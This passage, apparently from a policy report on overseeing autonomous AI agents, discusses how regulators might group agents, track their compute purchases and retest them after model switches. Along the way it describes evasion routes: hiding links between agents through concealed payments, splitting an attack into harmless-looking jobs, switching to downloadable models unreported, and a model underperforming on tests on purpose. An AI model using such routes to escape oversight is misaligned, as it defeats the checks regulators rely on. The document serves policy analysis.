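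Agents can't be grouped by who controls them if each copy has its own wallet and nobody controls any of them. Grouping them by their code would be too broad, since thousands of unrelated people run the same free program. An inspector could treat two agents as one if money has moved between them or if one started the other, but an agent could try to hide the link by paying through services that conceal transactions.

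Qu and colleagues also suggest watching for unusual patterns in how software rents computers, regardless of who owns the software. For example, a hosting company might notice that one account had opened twenty servers overnight without a person ever logging in. This test measures what an agent buys instead of what it earns, so it works equally well on subsidized agents, and an agent can't evade it by using a nominal sponsor or splitting its income. However, it would also flag many ordinary businesses that rent servers automatically when their websites get busy.

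Splitting an attack among copies of an agent can defeat a capability test too. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign broke its attack into small jobs that looked harmless individually. An evaluator who tests each copy alone could pass all of them, so the test has to cover the copies working together, with the software that coordinates them.

### When the agent gets a new model

A test result for an agent also goes out of date when the agent switches to a new model, which agents built on text files can easily do.

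Suppose one in ten harmless agents in the invented population moves to a model capable of serious harm during the year. That adds 499 capable agents to the self-funding group and 9,401 to the subsidized group. The country then has 10,900 capable agents, but even a perfect test in January would have listed only 1,000 of them. These upgrades undermine the rule far more than the weaker capability test's failure to detect a fifth of capable agents.

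Retesting every agent after each change would be very expensive, but most of the work has to be done only once per model. Evaluators can classify a model when it is released, and an agent can take on that classification when it starts using the model. An agent that switches from a weak model to Astra, for example, would immediately have heavy duties. Its owner or host would have to report the change, and the model's seller could check the report against its customer list.

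Better scaffolding or wider access is also a reason to test again, even if the model stays the same. But minor updates are constant, and requiring a full evaluation for each would soon produce reports that nobody read. Running a short standard test after every change, and a full evaluation only when the score jumps, would take much less work. It would miss some changes, especially in a model that performed badly on purpose.

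Downloadable models are again the weak point, because a user can switch to one without any seller knowing. A regulator would have to rely on the owner's honesty, and an agent with no owner has nobody to file the report. That leaves the agent's behaviour and purchases as evidence. For example, a sudden move to a much larger rented computer may mean that it has started running a bigger model. The hosting company can see the move whether the agent paid with its own earnings or somebody else's money.
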